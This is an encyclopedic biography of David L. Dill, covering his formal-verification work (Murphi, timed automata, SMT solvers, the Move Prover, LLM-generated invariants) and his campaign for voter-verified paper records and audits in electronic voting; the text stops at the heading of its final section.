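# David L. Dill: formal verification, voting security and neural networks

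## Education, Stanford career and the Murphi model checker

David L. Dill (born 1957) is a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Stanford University. His field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in all its possible behaviors. Since the 1980s he has worked on such proofs for circuits, multiprocessor protocols, real-time systems, smart contracts and neural networks. He also led a public campaign for paper records in electronic voting.

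Dill earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1979, then a master's (1982) and a doctorate (1987) from Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Senate Rules Committee's biography, *David L. Dill*. His adviser was Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking. Dill recalls in his slides *Ken's Graduate Career* that he was the second PhD student in Clarke's group at Carnegie Mellon. He joined the Stanford faculty in September 1987, became the first holder of the Donald E. Knuth chair in the School of Engineering in 2016, and retired in 2017.

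He was also chief scientist of 0-In Design Automation, a company he helped found, from July 1995 to September 1996. Its tools inserted checking logic into circuit designs, then used simulation and formal verification together to establish that the checks held. *David Dill @ 60 Workshop*, the page for a 2017 gathering in his honor, lists him as chief scientist of LocusPoint Networks from 2016. He then worked on blockchain technology at Facebook, now Meta, from 2018 to 2023. Those dates come from The Org's *David Dill*, a directory entry rather than an official biography. Some university pages, such as Stanford University's *David Dill*, are out of date and still place him at Facebook.

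### Proof, testing and model checking

Engineers mostly check a design by running or simulating it on many inputs, but each run shows only one case. Clarke, McMillan and colleagues warn in *Symbolic Model Checking* that anything short of exhaustive simulation can miss important events, especially when the system has many states. Concurrent systems, in which several parts run at once, are particularly hard to test because an error may appear only when two messages cross in a certain order, and may not reappear when the test is rerun.

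Formal verification proves properties of all of a system's possible runs instead of testing a sample of them. It needs a model of the system and a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The proof does not cover anything the real chip does that the model omits, or any requirement missing from the specification.

Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed it at about the same time. Model checking proves a property by automatically exploring every state that a system model can reach, where a state is one complete assignment of values to the model's variables. The simplest property to check is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. When an invariant fails, the program prints a counterexample, a concrete run that violates it. In "The Birth of Model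 Checking", his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Clarke remarks that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gains components. Ten components with ten states each have 10 billion joint states, and an eleventh multiplies that by ten.

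Dill's case for model checking was economic. He argued in *Model Checking* that formal methods had had less impact than their supporters hoped because the ratio of cost to benefit was unacceptable in many cases and unproven in most. Model checkers reduce the labor because they are mostly automatic.

### Asynchronous circuits and 10^20 states

Dill's dissertation, which MIT Press published as *Trace theory for automatic hierarchical verification of speed-independent circuits* (1989), concerns asynchronous circuits that must work correctly however long each component takes to respond. Most chips use a central clock to keep time, but in an asynchronous circuit each part signals the next when it is done. These signals can arrive in too many different orders for a designer to check reliably by hand.

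Dill modeled a circuit by its traces, meaning the sequences of signal changes that can occur in it, and automated the comparison of an implementation with its specification. The comparison is hierarchical, so once a module has passed, the designer can use its specification in place of its inner workings when checking the larger circuit. A simpler form of the theory handles safety properties (nothing bad ever happens), and a fuller form adds liveness (something good eventually happens) and fairness (no part waits forever for its turn). The ACM, the main professional society in computing, gave the dissertation a Distinguished Dissertation award in 1988.

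Model checkers at that time stored states one by one. The first one at Carnegie Mellon was EMC, which Clarke wrote in Lisp. Dill remembers that it struggled to examine a few thousand states, but Clarke says it could handle between 10,000 and 100,000, at about 100 states per second. Checking a system with 10^20 states at that rate would take some 30 billion years.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic model checking*, did away with the list. Dill was one of the five authors. Their method represents a whole set of states by one logical formula. If a state consists of 70 bits, the formula "the first bit is 0" picks out 2^69 of them, about 6 × 10^20. The search then operates on formulas. Let $R_k$ be the set of states that the system can reach in at most $k$ steps, and let $T(s,t)$ hold when it can move from state $s$ to state $t$ in one step. Then

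$$R_{k+1}(t) = R_k(t) \lor \exists s\,[R_k(s) \land T(s,t)]$$

The program repeats this until $R_{k+1} = R_k$, when it has found every reachable state. To tell whether two formulas describe the same set, it uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a data structure from Randal Bryant. For a fixed order of the variables, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, so the program only has to check whether the two diagrams are the same. The diagrams are often compact but not guaranteed to be.

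The paper won a Test-of-Time Award in 2010 from the conference where it first appeared. Dill gives most of the credit to Kenneth McMillan, who had worked out symbolic model checking within months of starting his PhD under Clarke.

### How Murphi works

When Dill arrived at Stanford, colleagues in his building were designing DASH, a large shared-memory multiprocessor. Each processor in such a machine keeps copies of some of the memory in its own cache, and a cache-coherence protocol keeps the copies consistent. When asked what most needed verifying, the designers often named this protocol. Dill describes what followed in "A Retrospective on Murphi", another chapter of the 2008 volume.

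Dill and three students, Andreas Drexler, Alan Hu and Han Yang, tried to verify a coherence protocol with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). They designed a language for describing protocols, which became Murphi (also written Murϕ). The BDD verifier had problems, so they wrote a simple program that listed states explicitly, to give Yang something to work with. They planned to discard this program after a few months, but it became the Murphi tool.

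A Murphi description consists of variables and guarded rules. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, and some assignments that change them. There are no processes or threads in the language. A processor is just a set of variables and rules, and concurrency comes from letting any rule fire whenever its guard is true. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Put the initial state in a queue of states to explore and in a table of visited states.
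2. Take a state from the queue and find every rule whose guard is true in it.
3. Fire each of these rules separately, which gives the successor states.
4. Check each new state against the invariants. If one fails, print the error trace, the sequence of states from the start to the failure, and stop.
5. Look the new state up in the table. If it is absent, add it to both the table and the queue.
6. Stop when the queue is empty. The search has then covered every reachable state.

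The verifier also reports deadlocks, states from which the system cannot move to any other, and users can put assertions inside the rules themselves.

Consider a toy protocol with three caches and one piece of data. Each cache is Invalid (I, no usable copy), Shared (S, a copy for reading) or Modified (M, a copy it has changed). Three rules apply to every cache:

- **Read:** if the cache is Invalid, it becomes Shared, and any Modified cache becomes Shared too.
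- **Write:** if the cache is not Modified, it becomes Modified and all the others become Invalid.
- **Evict:** if the cache is not Invalid, it becomes Invalid.

The invariant is that if one cache holds a Modified copy, no other cache holds a copy. Three caches with three possible conditions each give 27 combinations, and 11 of them satisfy the invariant: eight that contain only I and S, and three with one M and two I's. A breadth-first search explores all states at one distance from the start before going further. Starting from III, it finds exactly those 11.

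| Steps from the start | New states | New states if the caches are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | III | III |
| 1 | SII, ISI, IIS, MII, IMI, IIM | SII, MII |
| 2 | SSI, SIS, ISS | SSI |
| 3 | SSS | SSS |
| **Total** | **11** | **5** |

If the designer forgets the second half of the write rule, other caches keep their copies and the search soon reaches an illegal state. The error trace might be III, SII, SMI, in which the first cache reads, the second writes, and the first is left with stale data. In a real protocol, a read or write takes several steps. A cache sends a request and waits while other caches send conflicting requests, and every message in transit is part of the state.

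Those messages also made the BDDs too large. A diagram tends to grow very large when closely related variables are far apart in its order, and a message in transit relates the variables of its sender to those of its receiver. Since any two processors may be exchanging messages, no single order keeps all the related variables close. Hu and Dill found two ways to shrink the diagrams, which worked moderately well on artificial examples. They never managed to verify a distributed coherence protocol with BDDs, and in 2008 Dill knew of nobody who had.

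### Searching fewer states, and storing less of each

The right-hand column of the table shows symmetry reduction, which Dill developed with his student Norris Ip. SII, ISI and IIS differ only in which cache holds the copy, so if one of them leads to no error, neither do the others. Murphi converts each new state to a standard representative before looking it up. In the toy example, sorting the letters is enough. In general, the conversion is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, and Murphi uses heuristics that are fast and reasonably accurate. The saving grows quickly with the number of caches. With $n$ caches, the toy example has $2^n + n$ legal states but only $n + 2$ representatives, so 20 caches give 1,048,596 states but only 22 representatives.

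If the caches are not really alike, say because the first one has priority, symmetry reduction could skip a state that leads to an error. To prevent this, Ip and Dill introduced a new data type, the scalarset. A description may store scalarset values and use them to index arrays or as parameters for families of rules, but the compiler rejects operations that would treat one value differently from another. Unexpectedly, scalarsets also made it possible to verify an infinite family of systems with one finite search. If a state has room for only three values of some scalarset, for example, the number of representatives stops growing however many values the type has.

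Memory was the other bottleneck. Murphi keeps visited states in a hash table, which scatters its entries, so the program slows by orders of magnitude once the table outgrows main memory. Ulrich Stern, then a visiting student from Germany, worked on hash compaction, a method that Pierre Wolper and Denis Leroy had recently published. The method stores a short numerical signature in place of each full state. But if a new state has the same signature as an old one, the search treats it as already visited and never explores the states that follow from it.

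Wolper and Leroy bounded this risk by the probability that any two visited states share a signature. With 10 million states and 40-bit signatures, one expects about 45 such pairs, so the bound is useless. Stern improved on it by using the fact that a search can miss a particular error only if it drops some state on the path to that error, and breadth-first search keeps the paths short. If the path has at most 100 states, the chance of a miss is at most about 100 × 10^7 / 2^40, or 0.1%. Stern also observed that two states can be confused only if they share a location in the hash table as well as a signature, which in effect adds bits to the signature without using more memory.

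With hash compaction, a search that finds no errors is no longer strictly a proof, because there is a small, calculable chance that it missed one. Error traces remain as reliable as before. Stern later moved most of the table to disk, which slowed the search slightly, and spread the search over many processors, with a speedup of 44 to 53 on a 63-processor machine.

### Use in industry, and limits

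Murphi's first major application was S3.mp, an experimental multiprocessor at Sun Microsystems. Dill did much of the work himself, and the tool found several bugs in the coherence protocol. From conversations with design teams, Dill got the impression that Murphi had been used at some point in developing the coherence protocols of almost every major commercial shared-memory multiprocessor. Other researchers used the tool on cryptographic protocols. In *An Executable Specification and Verifier for Relaxed Memory Order*, Park and Dill used it to specify the memory models of the SPARC Version 9 architecture, so that programmers could generate every possible outcome of a small multiprocessor program. Murphi is still taught at the University of L'Aquila, where Melatti's *The Murphi Model Checker* (2025) introduces it to students as the simplest of the model checkers.

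In these projects, Murphi usually verified a scaled-down model of the machine. A real machine might have hundreds of processors and millions of cache lines (the blocks in which caches hold data), while a typical model had three processors and one line holding a single bit. Dill recommends starting with the smallest model that makes any sense, fixing its bugs and then scaling up a little. Small models exposed subtle errors that system-level simulation would rarely have reached, and the errors were easier to understand. But outside the special scalarset case, verifying a design with three processors does not prove that it works with three hundred. Dill accepts this limitation. His first lesson from the project is that hunting bugs is more worthwhile than proving correctness, because bugs are easier to find than proofs and a designer who distrusts a proof can still see that a bug is real.

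He regretted the weakness on liveness more. The student Seungjoon Park implemented checks for some common liveness properties, but almost every major efficiency gain conflicted with them. Symmetry reduction in its basic form does not preserve liveness, and the memory savings depend on breadth-first search, while the known methods for checking liveness during the search are generally depth-first. Dill thought safety was more important in practice, if one has to choose. Even so, several of his students "verified" class projects only because their protocols livelocked, running forever without making progress, before reaching an error state.

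Murphi also lacked pointers and dynamically allocated memory. Dill left them out to discourage users from writing models with enormous states, but later doubted the decision because it made some software awkward to model.

### Computational biology and the academies

Dill's later research included computational biology. He was a coauthor of a 2016 paper on *Caulobacter crescentus*, a bacterium that divides into two unlike cells, which identified GapR, a protein the bacterium needs to grow and divide this way. His cancer research looked for synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but not of both. If a tumor has already lost one gene, a drug against its partner might kill the tumor and spare healthy cells. *Systematic discovery of mutation-specific synthetic lethals* (Sinha, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), with Dill as senior author, used data from human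 tumors of 12 cancer types to predict 145,891 partners for 3,120 mutations. The researchers validated one pair extensively, the *IDH1* mutation and the gene *ACACA* in leukemia, using gene targeting and human tumor cells transplanted into animals. Comparison with laboratory screens showed that the predictions contained more true pairs than expected by chance, though most remained unconfirmed.

The National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences both elected Dill in 2013. The National Academy of Engineering chose him for "the development of techniques to verify hardware, software, and electronic voting systems", according to the citation reprinted in *National Academy of Engineering elects new Members* (Lazowska, 2013). The American Academy's *David L. Dill* credits him with a key role in developing today's industrial verification technology. It cites Murphi,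 his work with Rajeev Alur on timed automata (finite-state machines with real-valued clocks), and a technique he developed with Jerry Burch for showing that a pipelined microprocessor, which overlaps the execution of its instructions, gives the same results as a non-pipelined one. It also cites the founding of 0-In and his part in making the security of electronic voting a national issue.

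## Timed automata, SMT solvers and smart-contract verification

Murphi keeps a table of visited states, so its search can finish only if the number of states is finite. A system that depends on exact timing has infinitely many states, since a delay can take any real value. Dill ran into this problem as a graduate student. The circuits in his thesis had to work for every possible gate delay, but engineers usually know some limits on the delays. Chuck Seitz, a circuit designer at Caltech, had designs that relied on such limits and asked Dill whether he could prove them correct.

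Other researchers modeled time by making finite automata count clock ticks. Dill distrusted this approach because asynchronous circuits have no clock. Instead he gave each gate a timer that starts at a real value between two bounds and counts down, and the gate's output changes when the timer reaches zero. He left the method out of his thesis and published it in 1989. By then Rajeev Alur, a second-year Stanford student whose adviser was abroad, had come to Dill looking for a research problem. Alur replaced the timers with clocks that count up. Two conferences rejected their joint paper before a third accepted it in 1990.

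### Timed automata

In Alur and Dill's *A theory of timed automata* (1994), the full journal version, a timed automaton has these parts:

- **Locations:** a finite set of control states, such as "idle" and "waiting".
- **Clocks:** real-valued variables that all start at 0 and increase at the same rate.
- **Guards:** conditions that compare clocks with constants. The automaton can take a transition only while its guard is true.
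- **Resets:** a transition may set any of the clocks back to 0.

A timed automaton can model a machine that must answer each request in under 2 seconds. Its request transition leads from idle to waiting and resets a clock $x$. Its response transition leads back to idle and has the guard $x < 2$.

Alur and Dill show that rounding every time to a small tick, which would avoid real numbers, can rule out behavior that is possible in real time. One of their automata produces an *a* at every whole second and a *b* after each *a*, with a delay that must keep shrinking, for example from 0.5 seconds to 0.25 to 0.125. It can run forever in real time, but if every delay has to be a multiple of some fixed tick, however small, the delays cannot go on shrinking and the automaton has no infinite run.

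Their solution was to group clock values that lead to the same possible futures. Let $c_x$ be the largest constant that any guard compares with clock $x$. (If some constants are fractions, one first multiplies all of them by a common denominator.) Two assignments of values to the clocks belong to the same region if they agree on:

1. the integer part of each clock $x$ up to $c_x$, beyond which its exact value no longer matters;
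2. the order of the fractional parts, among clocks that have not passed their largest constants;
3. which of those fractional parts are zero.

The clocks' integer parts, and which of their fractional parts are zero, determine which guards are true now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For instance, if $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.7$, $y$ reaches 1 before $x$ does.

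In the request example there is one clock, and its largest constant is 2. This gives six regions:

$$x=0,\quad 0<x<1,\quad x=1,\quad 1<x<2,\quad x=2,\quad x>2$$

The machine can respond in the first four regions but not in the last two. In general, one clock with largest constant $c$ has $2c+2$ regions. Each pair of a location and a region becomes one state of an ordinary finite automaton, which a program can search. To rule out runs with infinitely many events in a finite time, the search also requires that every clock, infinitely often, either equals zero or exceeds its largest constant.

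This search determines whether an automaton has any accepting runs, which is called the emptiness problem. To verify a system, one can combine it with an automaton that accepts only forbidden behavior and check that the combination has none. Alur and Dill proved that the emptiness problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the automaton, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

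No algorithm can decide, for every timed automaton, whether it accepts every possible timed sequence of events, a problem called universality. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether every behavior of one timed automaton is also a behavior of another, which is the natural way to compare an implementation with its specification. Dill had strongly expected both problems to be decidable. For every ordinary finite automaton there is another that accepts exactly what the first one rejects, and he thought the same would be true of timed automata. Alur took several months to prove that it is not. Comparing an implementation with its specification becomes decidable, and PSPACE-complete, if the specification is deterministic, meaning that each timed sequence of events has at most one run.

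Regions are good for proofs but make a poor data structure. If some other guard in the request example needed millisecond precision, $x<2$ would become $x<2000$, and the six regions would become 4,002. More clocks make things much worse. Alur and Dill bound the number of regions for a set of clocks $C$ by

$$|C|!\cdot 2^{|C|}\cdot\prod_{x\in C}(2c_x+2)$$

The bound is loose. Two clocks with largest constants 2 and 1 have 28 regions, while the formula gives 192. But for ten clocks, each with largest constant 10, the bound is about $10^{23}$ regions per location.

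Tools such as UPPAAL, whose developers also won a prize in 2013, therefore use zones. A zone is the set of clock values that satisfy some bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them, such as $x \le 2000$ and $x-y\le 3$. One zone can cover many regions. Dill's 1989 paper had already introduced the matrices that store these bounds, and a shortest-path algorithm combines the bounds. For example, $x-y\le 3$ and $y-z\le 2$ together imply $x-z\le 5$, just as roads of lengths 3 and 2 make a route of length 5. Zones usually save a lot of computation, but they do not change the worst case.

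In 2008 Alur and Dill received the first CAV Award, from the Computer Aided Verification conference, for the 1990 paper. In its announcement, CAV (2008) called timed automata the standard model for verifying real-time systems. The 1994 paper won the first Alonzo Church Award in 2016. According to SIGLOG's *The 2016 Alonzo Church Award for Outstanding Contributions to Logic and Computation* (2016), virtually every decidability result for real-time systems has since used regions. The paper has been cited over 10,000 times, according to SIGACT's *2024 Knuth Prize* (2024). Dill has said it took him a very long time to feel confident that timed automata were useful for anything.

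### Checking pipelined processors

Microprocessors have finitely many states, but far too many to list. Thirty-two registers of 32 bits each already allow $2^{1024}$ combinations. Pipelining adds a second difficulty, because a pipelined processor holds several unfinished instructions at once, while its specification describes a machine that runs one instruction at a time. There may be no moment when the registers of the two machines match.

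In 1994 Burch and Dill, in *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, got around this by finishing the instructions before making the comparison. Most processors have an input that stalls them, so that they accept no new instructions while those in the pipeline continue. Stalling for enough cycles flushes the pipeline. Let $\mathrm{Abs}(q)$ be the result of flushing state $q$ and keeping only what a programmer can see: the registers, the memory and the program counter. If $F_{\text{impl}}$ is one step of the pipelined processor and $F_{\text{spec}}$ one step of the simple machine, then for every state $q$ and input $I$ the verifier must prove

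$$\mathrm{Abs}(F_{\text{impl}}(q,I)) = F_{\text{spec}}(\mathrm{Abs}(q),I)$$

On the left side of the equation, the pipeline takes in a new instruction and then finishes every instruction it holds. On the right, it finishes the old instructions first, and the simple machine then runs the new one. If both sides always give the same result, by induction the two machines agree on programs of any length. The verifier never has to explore reachable states, because the equation covers all states at once. Sometimes a user must supply an invariant to exclude states the processor can never enter, though none of the paper's examples needed one.

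The formula would still be enormous if it described every bit of an adder, so Burch and Dill replaced the arithmetic unit with an uninterpreted function, a symbol $f$ about which the verifier assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is enough to catch errors in the control logic, where, according to many designers, most bugs occur. Suppose one instruction computes $f(a,b)$ and the next needs that result before the pipeline has written it to a register. The pipeline should forward the new value. If it uses the register's old contents $r$ instead, correctness would require $f(f(a,b),c) = f(r,c)$, which is not true for every $f$, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The method does not check the arithmetic unit itself, which someone has to verify separately.

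The time an earlier BDD method took to verify a small three-stage pipeline grew roughly with the square of the data width and the cube of the number of registers. Burch and Dill's verifier took 370 milliseconds, regardless of either. It also verified a five-stage implementation of part of DLX, a teaching architecture, in under 66 seconds. When they introduced a bug in the forwarding logic, it produced three counterexamples in about 8 seconds. Commercial processors were much more complex, and the method did not yet handle interrupts or memory systems, both common sources of bugs.

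### SMT solvers

The Stanford Validity Checker (SVC) grew out of the processor work's need for a fast program to check large formulas, as Barrett (2011) recounts in *From SVC to CVC4*. Clark Barrett, then a student of Dill's, wrote SVC with Dill, Jeremy Levitt and others. It was an early example of what is now called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula about numbers, arrays, functions and the like true. To prove a property, a user runs the solver to search for values that violate it, and if none exist, the property always holds.

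A formula often mixes several theories, each with its own decision procedure. Consider

$$x\le y \;\land\; y\le x \;\land\; f(x)\ne f(y)$$

The arithmetic procedure checks the two inequalities and finds them consistent, since they hold whenever $x=y$. A separate procedure for uninterpreted functions checks $f(x)\ne f(y)$, which is also consistent by itself. But the arithmetic procedure can deduce $x=y$ and pass that equality to the function procedure, which then derives $f(x)=f(y)$. This contradicts $f(x)\ne f(y)$, so no values satisfy the formula. Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published this method of combination in 1979. Its most basic restriction is that the theories may share no symbols except the equals sign.

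Formulas in practice also contain many *ands* and *ors*, and Barrett lists SVC's primitive handling of them among its problems. *CVC* (Stump, Barrett and Dill, 2002) presented a successor that gave this job to Chaff, a fast solver for purely Boolean (SAT) problems. Suppose the middle part of the formula above were "$y\le x$ or $p$", with $p$ an unrelated statement. Chaff might first try making $y\le x$ true. The theory procedures would find the contradiction and return it to Chaff as a new constraint: these three conditions cannot all hold. Chaff would then make $y\le x$ false and $p$ true, and the formula would be satisfiable.

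CVC finished one processor benchmark in 0.7 seconds, while SVC had not finished after 10,000 seconds. CVC was slower on a few small problems, including three DLX formulas that SVC solved in 0.2 seconds each. CVC could also produce a proof of each formula it found valid, which a separate program could check, so users did not have to trust CVC's 150,000 lines of code. According to CVC4's *History of CVC*, CVC was followed by CVC Lite, CVC3 and then CVC4, a complete rewrite. The author note in Barrett's *Efficient Solvers for Satisfiability Modulo Theories* credits his 2003 thesis, which Dill supervised, with laying the groundwork for the architecture of modern SMT solvers.

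Software was also hard to verify because computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. An 8-bit number wraps around at 256, so 250 + 10 gives 4. *A Decision Procedure for Bit-Vectors and Arrays* (Ganesh and Dill, 2007) described STP, a solver for this kind of arithmetic and for the large arrays that represent a program's memory. STP simplifies a formula at the level of whole words, then translates it into single bits for a SAT solver.

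One of the main programs that used STP was EXE, a bug-finding tool that Cadar, Ganesh, Dill and colleagues presented in *EXE*. EXE runs a program on symbolic input, which can initially have any value, and records what each step implies about that input. When the program tests a condition on the input, EXE splits the run into two branches, one where the condition is true and one where it is false.

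Suppose a program reads a byte $n$, checks that the 8-bit sum $n+10$ is below 50, and then uses $n$ to index a table of 50 entries. On the branch where the check succeeds, EXE can use STP to check whether $n$ could still be 50 or more. The value $n=250$ passes the check, although ordinary arithmetic would rule it out, because the 8-bit sum wraps around to 4. EXE then gives the developer a concrete input that makes the program read outside the table. Twenty independent conditions give about a million paths, so on a large program EXE is useful for finding bugs but not for proving their absence.

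The 2021 CAV Award went to 21 people, including Dill, Barrett and Aaron Stump, for founding the theory and practice of SMT. According to CAV (2021), several groups independently had the decisive idea of using a fast SAT solver to drive the search in 2002. Dill and Barrett later extended SMT methods to neural networks built from ReLU functions.

### The Move Prover

At Facebook, Dill worked on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Mistakes in them are expensive and hard to reverse. The company was developing a blockchain called Diem (originally Libra) and Move, a language for its contracts. *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) described a verifier that developers could run routinely while they worked.

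Consider a function that withdraws an amount $a$ from an account with balance $b$. Its specification might state that the function aborts only if $b<a$, and that otherwise the new balance is $b-a$. Verification then goes as follows:

1. The compiler turns the function into bytecode, and the prover attaches the specification to it.
2. The prover simplifies the bytecode and translates it into Boogie, an intermediate language for program verification.
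3. Boogie generates a formula that is satisfiable only if some run violates the specification.
4. An SMT solver, such as Z3 from Microsoft, searches for values that satisfy the formula.
5. If there are none, the function meets its specification. If the solver finds some, the prover presents them as an error in the original source code.

If the programmer wrote "abort if $b\le a$" by mistake, the solver would look for values with $b\le a$ but not $b<a$. It might return $b=a=1$, the case of a customer who withdraws the entire balance. A test suite could easily miss this case.

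Dill and colleagues attribute the prover's practicality to the simplicity of Move and its contracts, and to three features of the prover's design. One is a memory model without aliases. In most languages, two names can refer to the same piece of memory, so each time a program writes to one variable, the verifier must prove that the others have not changed. Move restricts references tightly enough for the prover to treat them as ordinary separate values. Barrett's slides illustrate the possible time savings with a different project, which verified 30 lines of C code. One case took 33.42 seconds with all of memory in one array, and 0.06 seconds with memory divided into separate regions.

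The prover also checks that invariants hold after every relevant change to stored data, except where a developer explicitly suspends them. A transfer between two accounts, for example, temporarily breaks the rule that the total stays constant, because the money leaves one account before it reaches the other. The prover replaces generic code, such as a function for any type of coin, with versions for particular types, which gives the solver simpler formulas.

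The prover could verify all the Move code for Diem in a few minutes. Developers had specified that code extensively, and any change to the Diem framework had to pass verification before entering the public repository. The prover checked the code that was meant to run, rather than a scaled-down model as Murphi did, but the proofs did not cover the blockchain software underneath.

Diem never launched. Regulators opposed it, and the association behind it sold its assets in early 2022. Move survived because former Diem engineers used it for two new blockchains, Aptos and Sui. Verification has continued too. *Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (2025), a comparison of the two contract languages, cites a project to secure the Aptos framework through formal verification.

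### Proposing invariants with language models

People still had to write Diem's specifications, and few software projects have developers willing to do as much. *ClassInvGen* (2025), which Dill and Barrett wrote with several colleagues, uses a large language model to do part of this work by generating class invariants for C++ programs. These are conditions that every object of a class must satisfy whenever one of its methods starts or finishes. In a doubly linked list, for example, going one item forward and then one back must return to the same item.

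The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, generates candidate invariants and test inputs for a class. It can draw on comments and variable names, which are hard to use in purely symbolic tools. The invariants are executable, so the tests can rule out any that fail during legitimate use of the class. On a benchmark of C++ classes, this combination outperformed both a language model given only the code and Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from values observed while a program runs.

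The researchers then tried the method on seven modules of Z3 itself. The most complex was the class that manages binary decision diagrams, the data structure behind Dill's 1990 work on symbolic model checking. Z3's developers confirmed most but not all of the new invariants. A candidate that passes every generated test may still fail on an untested input. To establish it as an invariant, a verifier must prove that every new object satisfies it and that every method preserves it.

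## Paper records for electronic voting

In early 2003 Santa Clara County, which includes Stanford, was preparing to spend $20 million on touch-screen direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machines, which store votes in computer memory. At a county meeting that January, Dill and several others testified against them. Dill had not planned to become an advocate, but according to Stanford Magazine's *Will Every Vote Count?* (2004), he read news accounts of electronic voting and noticed that they described no way to check a vote after casting it.

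He began circulating a petition, which is now Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*. It asked governments not to buy or use voting machines without a "voter-verifiable audit trail", meaning a permanent record of each vote that the voter can check before submitting the vote and that is difficult or impossible to alter afterwards. The definition allows any medium, but Dill thought paper was the only proven one.

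Government Technology's *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks*, an early report on the petition, counted 88 signers. More than 900 computing professionals had signed by August 2003, and the total reached 5,500 by the following spring. Dill told Stanford Magazine that he had expected the matter to be settled once the experts agreed, but "not everybody believes experts".

### Why verified software would not be enough

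Dill had spent 20 years proving that systems were correct, and he drew on that experience to argue against relying on such proofs in elections.

A DRE machine can show a voter one set of choices and store another, so errors and tampering can go unnoticed. In *Voting and Technology*, Dill, Schneier and Simons (2003) describe a machine in Middlesex County, New Jersey, that took 65 votes in 2000. It recorded none for the Democratic and Republican candidates for one office, although their running mates received 27 votes each. The manufacturer's representative said that voters had skipped those two candidates, but without paper records nobody could check this explanation. Dill, Schneier and Simons worried more about tampering than about accidents, because one person at a manufacturer could alter software that later ran on tens of thousands of machines.

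Inspection and testing cannot rule out malicious code. Testing finds the obvious bugs, but someone who plants malicious code will design it to pass the tests. In his slides *Openness & Security*, Dill lists ways such code could stay dormant until a real election, such as waiting for the date, for typical voter behavior, or for a signal from someone at the polling place. Formal verification covers cases that tests miss, but Dill says that even this does not solve the problem, because nobody can verify that the program running in the machine is the one that was checked. Dill and colleagues wrote that very special hardware might be an exception, but doubted that even this would be enough.

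**The secret ballot prevents a later check.** Banks also depend on imperfect software, but their records name the parties to each transaction, and customers can compare their statements with what they spent. Election records must not link voters to their votes. In an exchange published by VotersUnite, Dill compared paperless voting to anonymous online banking without receipts or statements.

Someone therefore has to check the record while the voter is still present, and the record must not depend on the software. Dill often explained this with an analogy he credited to the computer scientists Dan Wallach and Drew Dean. In it, a voter dictates choices to a scribe behind a curtain and never sees the ballot. Few people would accept this arrangement, however carefully officials chose the scribe, but it becomes reasonable if the scribe has to show the voter the ballot.

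The argument does not require evidence that anyone has stolen an election. In *Testimony*, Dill (2005) told the Senate Rules Committee that the debate should be about transparency and that an election's real purpose is "to convince the losers that they lost". An accurate count does not convince them if nobody can check it. A month later, in *Testimony of David L. Dill*, Dill (2005) told the federal Election Assistance Commission that officials owe their legitimacy to people knowing that elections are fair and accurate. That year he also testified before the Commission on Federal Election Reform, which former president Jimmy Carter and former secretary of state James Baker chaired.

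### How paper checks the machine

A voter-verified paper record allows officials to use computers without trusting them. The procedure that Dill recommended works like this:

1. The voter marks a paper ballot by hand, or a machine prints one.
2. The voter checks it and can reject it if it is wrong.
3. The paper goes into a locked ballot box. Voters may not take it home, since it would let them prove to a buyer how they voted.
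4. A machine counts the votes, while officials and observers from different parties guard the paper.
5. Officials draw a random sample of the paper, count it by hand and compare the result with the machine's.
6. If they find differences that they cannot explain, or that the machine caused, they enlarge the sample, if necessary to a full hand count. The paper takes precedence over the electronic total.

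The order of the first three steps matters. California law at the time let machines print their paper copies after the polls closed. Dill objected in MIT Technology Review's *Valid Voting?* (2004) that these printouts would only copy the electronic memory. If the machine had stored the wrong vote, the printout would repeat it, and a recount would always agree with the original count.

The sample in step 5 can be surprisingly small. Suppose a machine has altered 1% of its records, and officials compare 300 randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record of each. The chance that they find at least one altered record is

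$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The chance that a sample finds an altered record is nearly the same for 100,000 ballots as for 10 million. It depends much more on the share of records altered. If 0.1% are altered, a sample of 300 finds one only 26% of the time, and officials need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Switching 1% of votes from one candidate to another changes the margin by two percentage points. Fewer switched votes can change the outcome of a closer race, so closer races need larger samples.

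The chance of detecting altered ballots also depends on whether officials sample whole precincts or individual ballots. Dill (2004), in *Draft statement on uncertified software*, proposed recounting randomly chosen precincts and consulting a statistician on how to choose them. If there were 1,000 precincts with 500 ballots each, and someone altered a fifth of the ballots in 50 precincts, 1% of all ballots would again be affected. Recounting 30 whole precincts would mean handling 15,000 ballots, with about a 79% chance of including an affected precinct. Comparing 300 individual ballots with their electronic records would be more likely to detect the changes and would involve one-fiftieth as many ballots, but it requires equipment that can match a paper ballot to its record without revealing the voter.

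In 2017 Dill wrote that researchers had devised audits much more efficient than those used in any state. One kind is the risk-limiting audit, in which officials keep sampling ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand.

### Objections and replies

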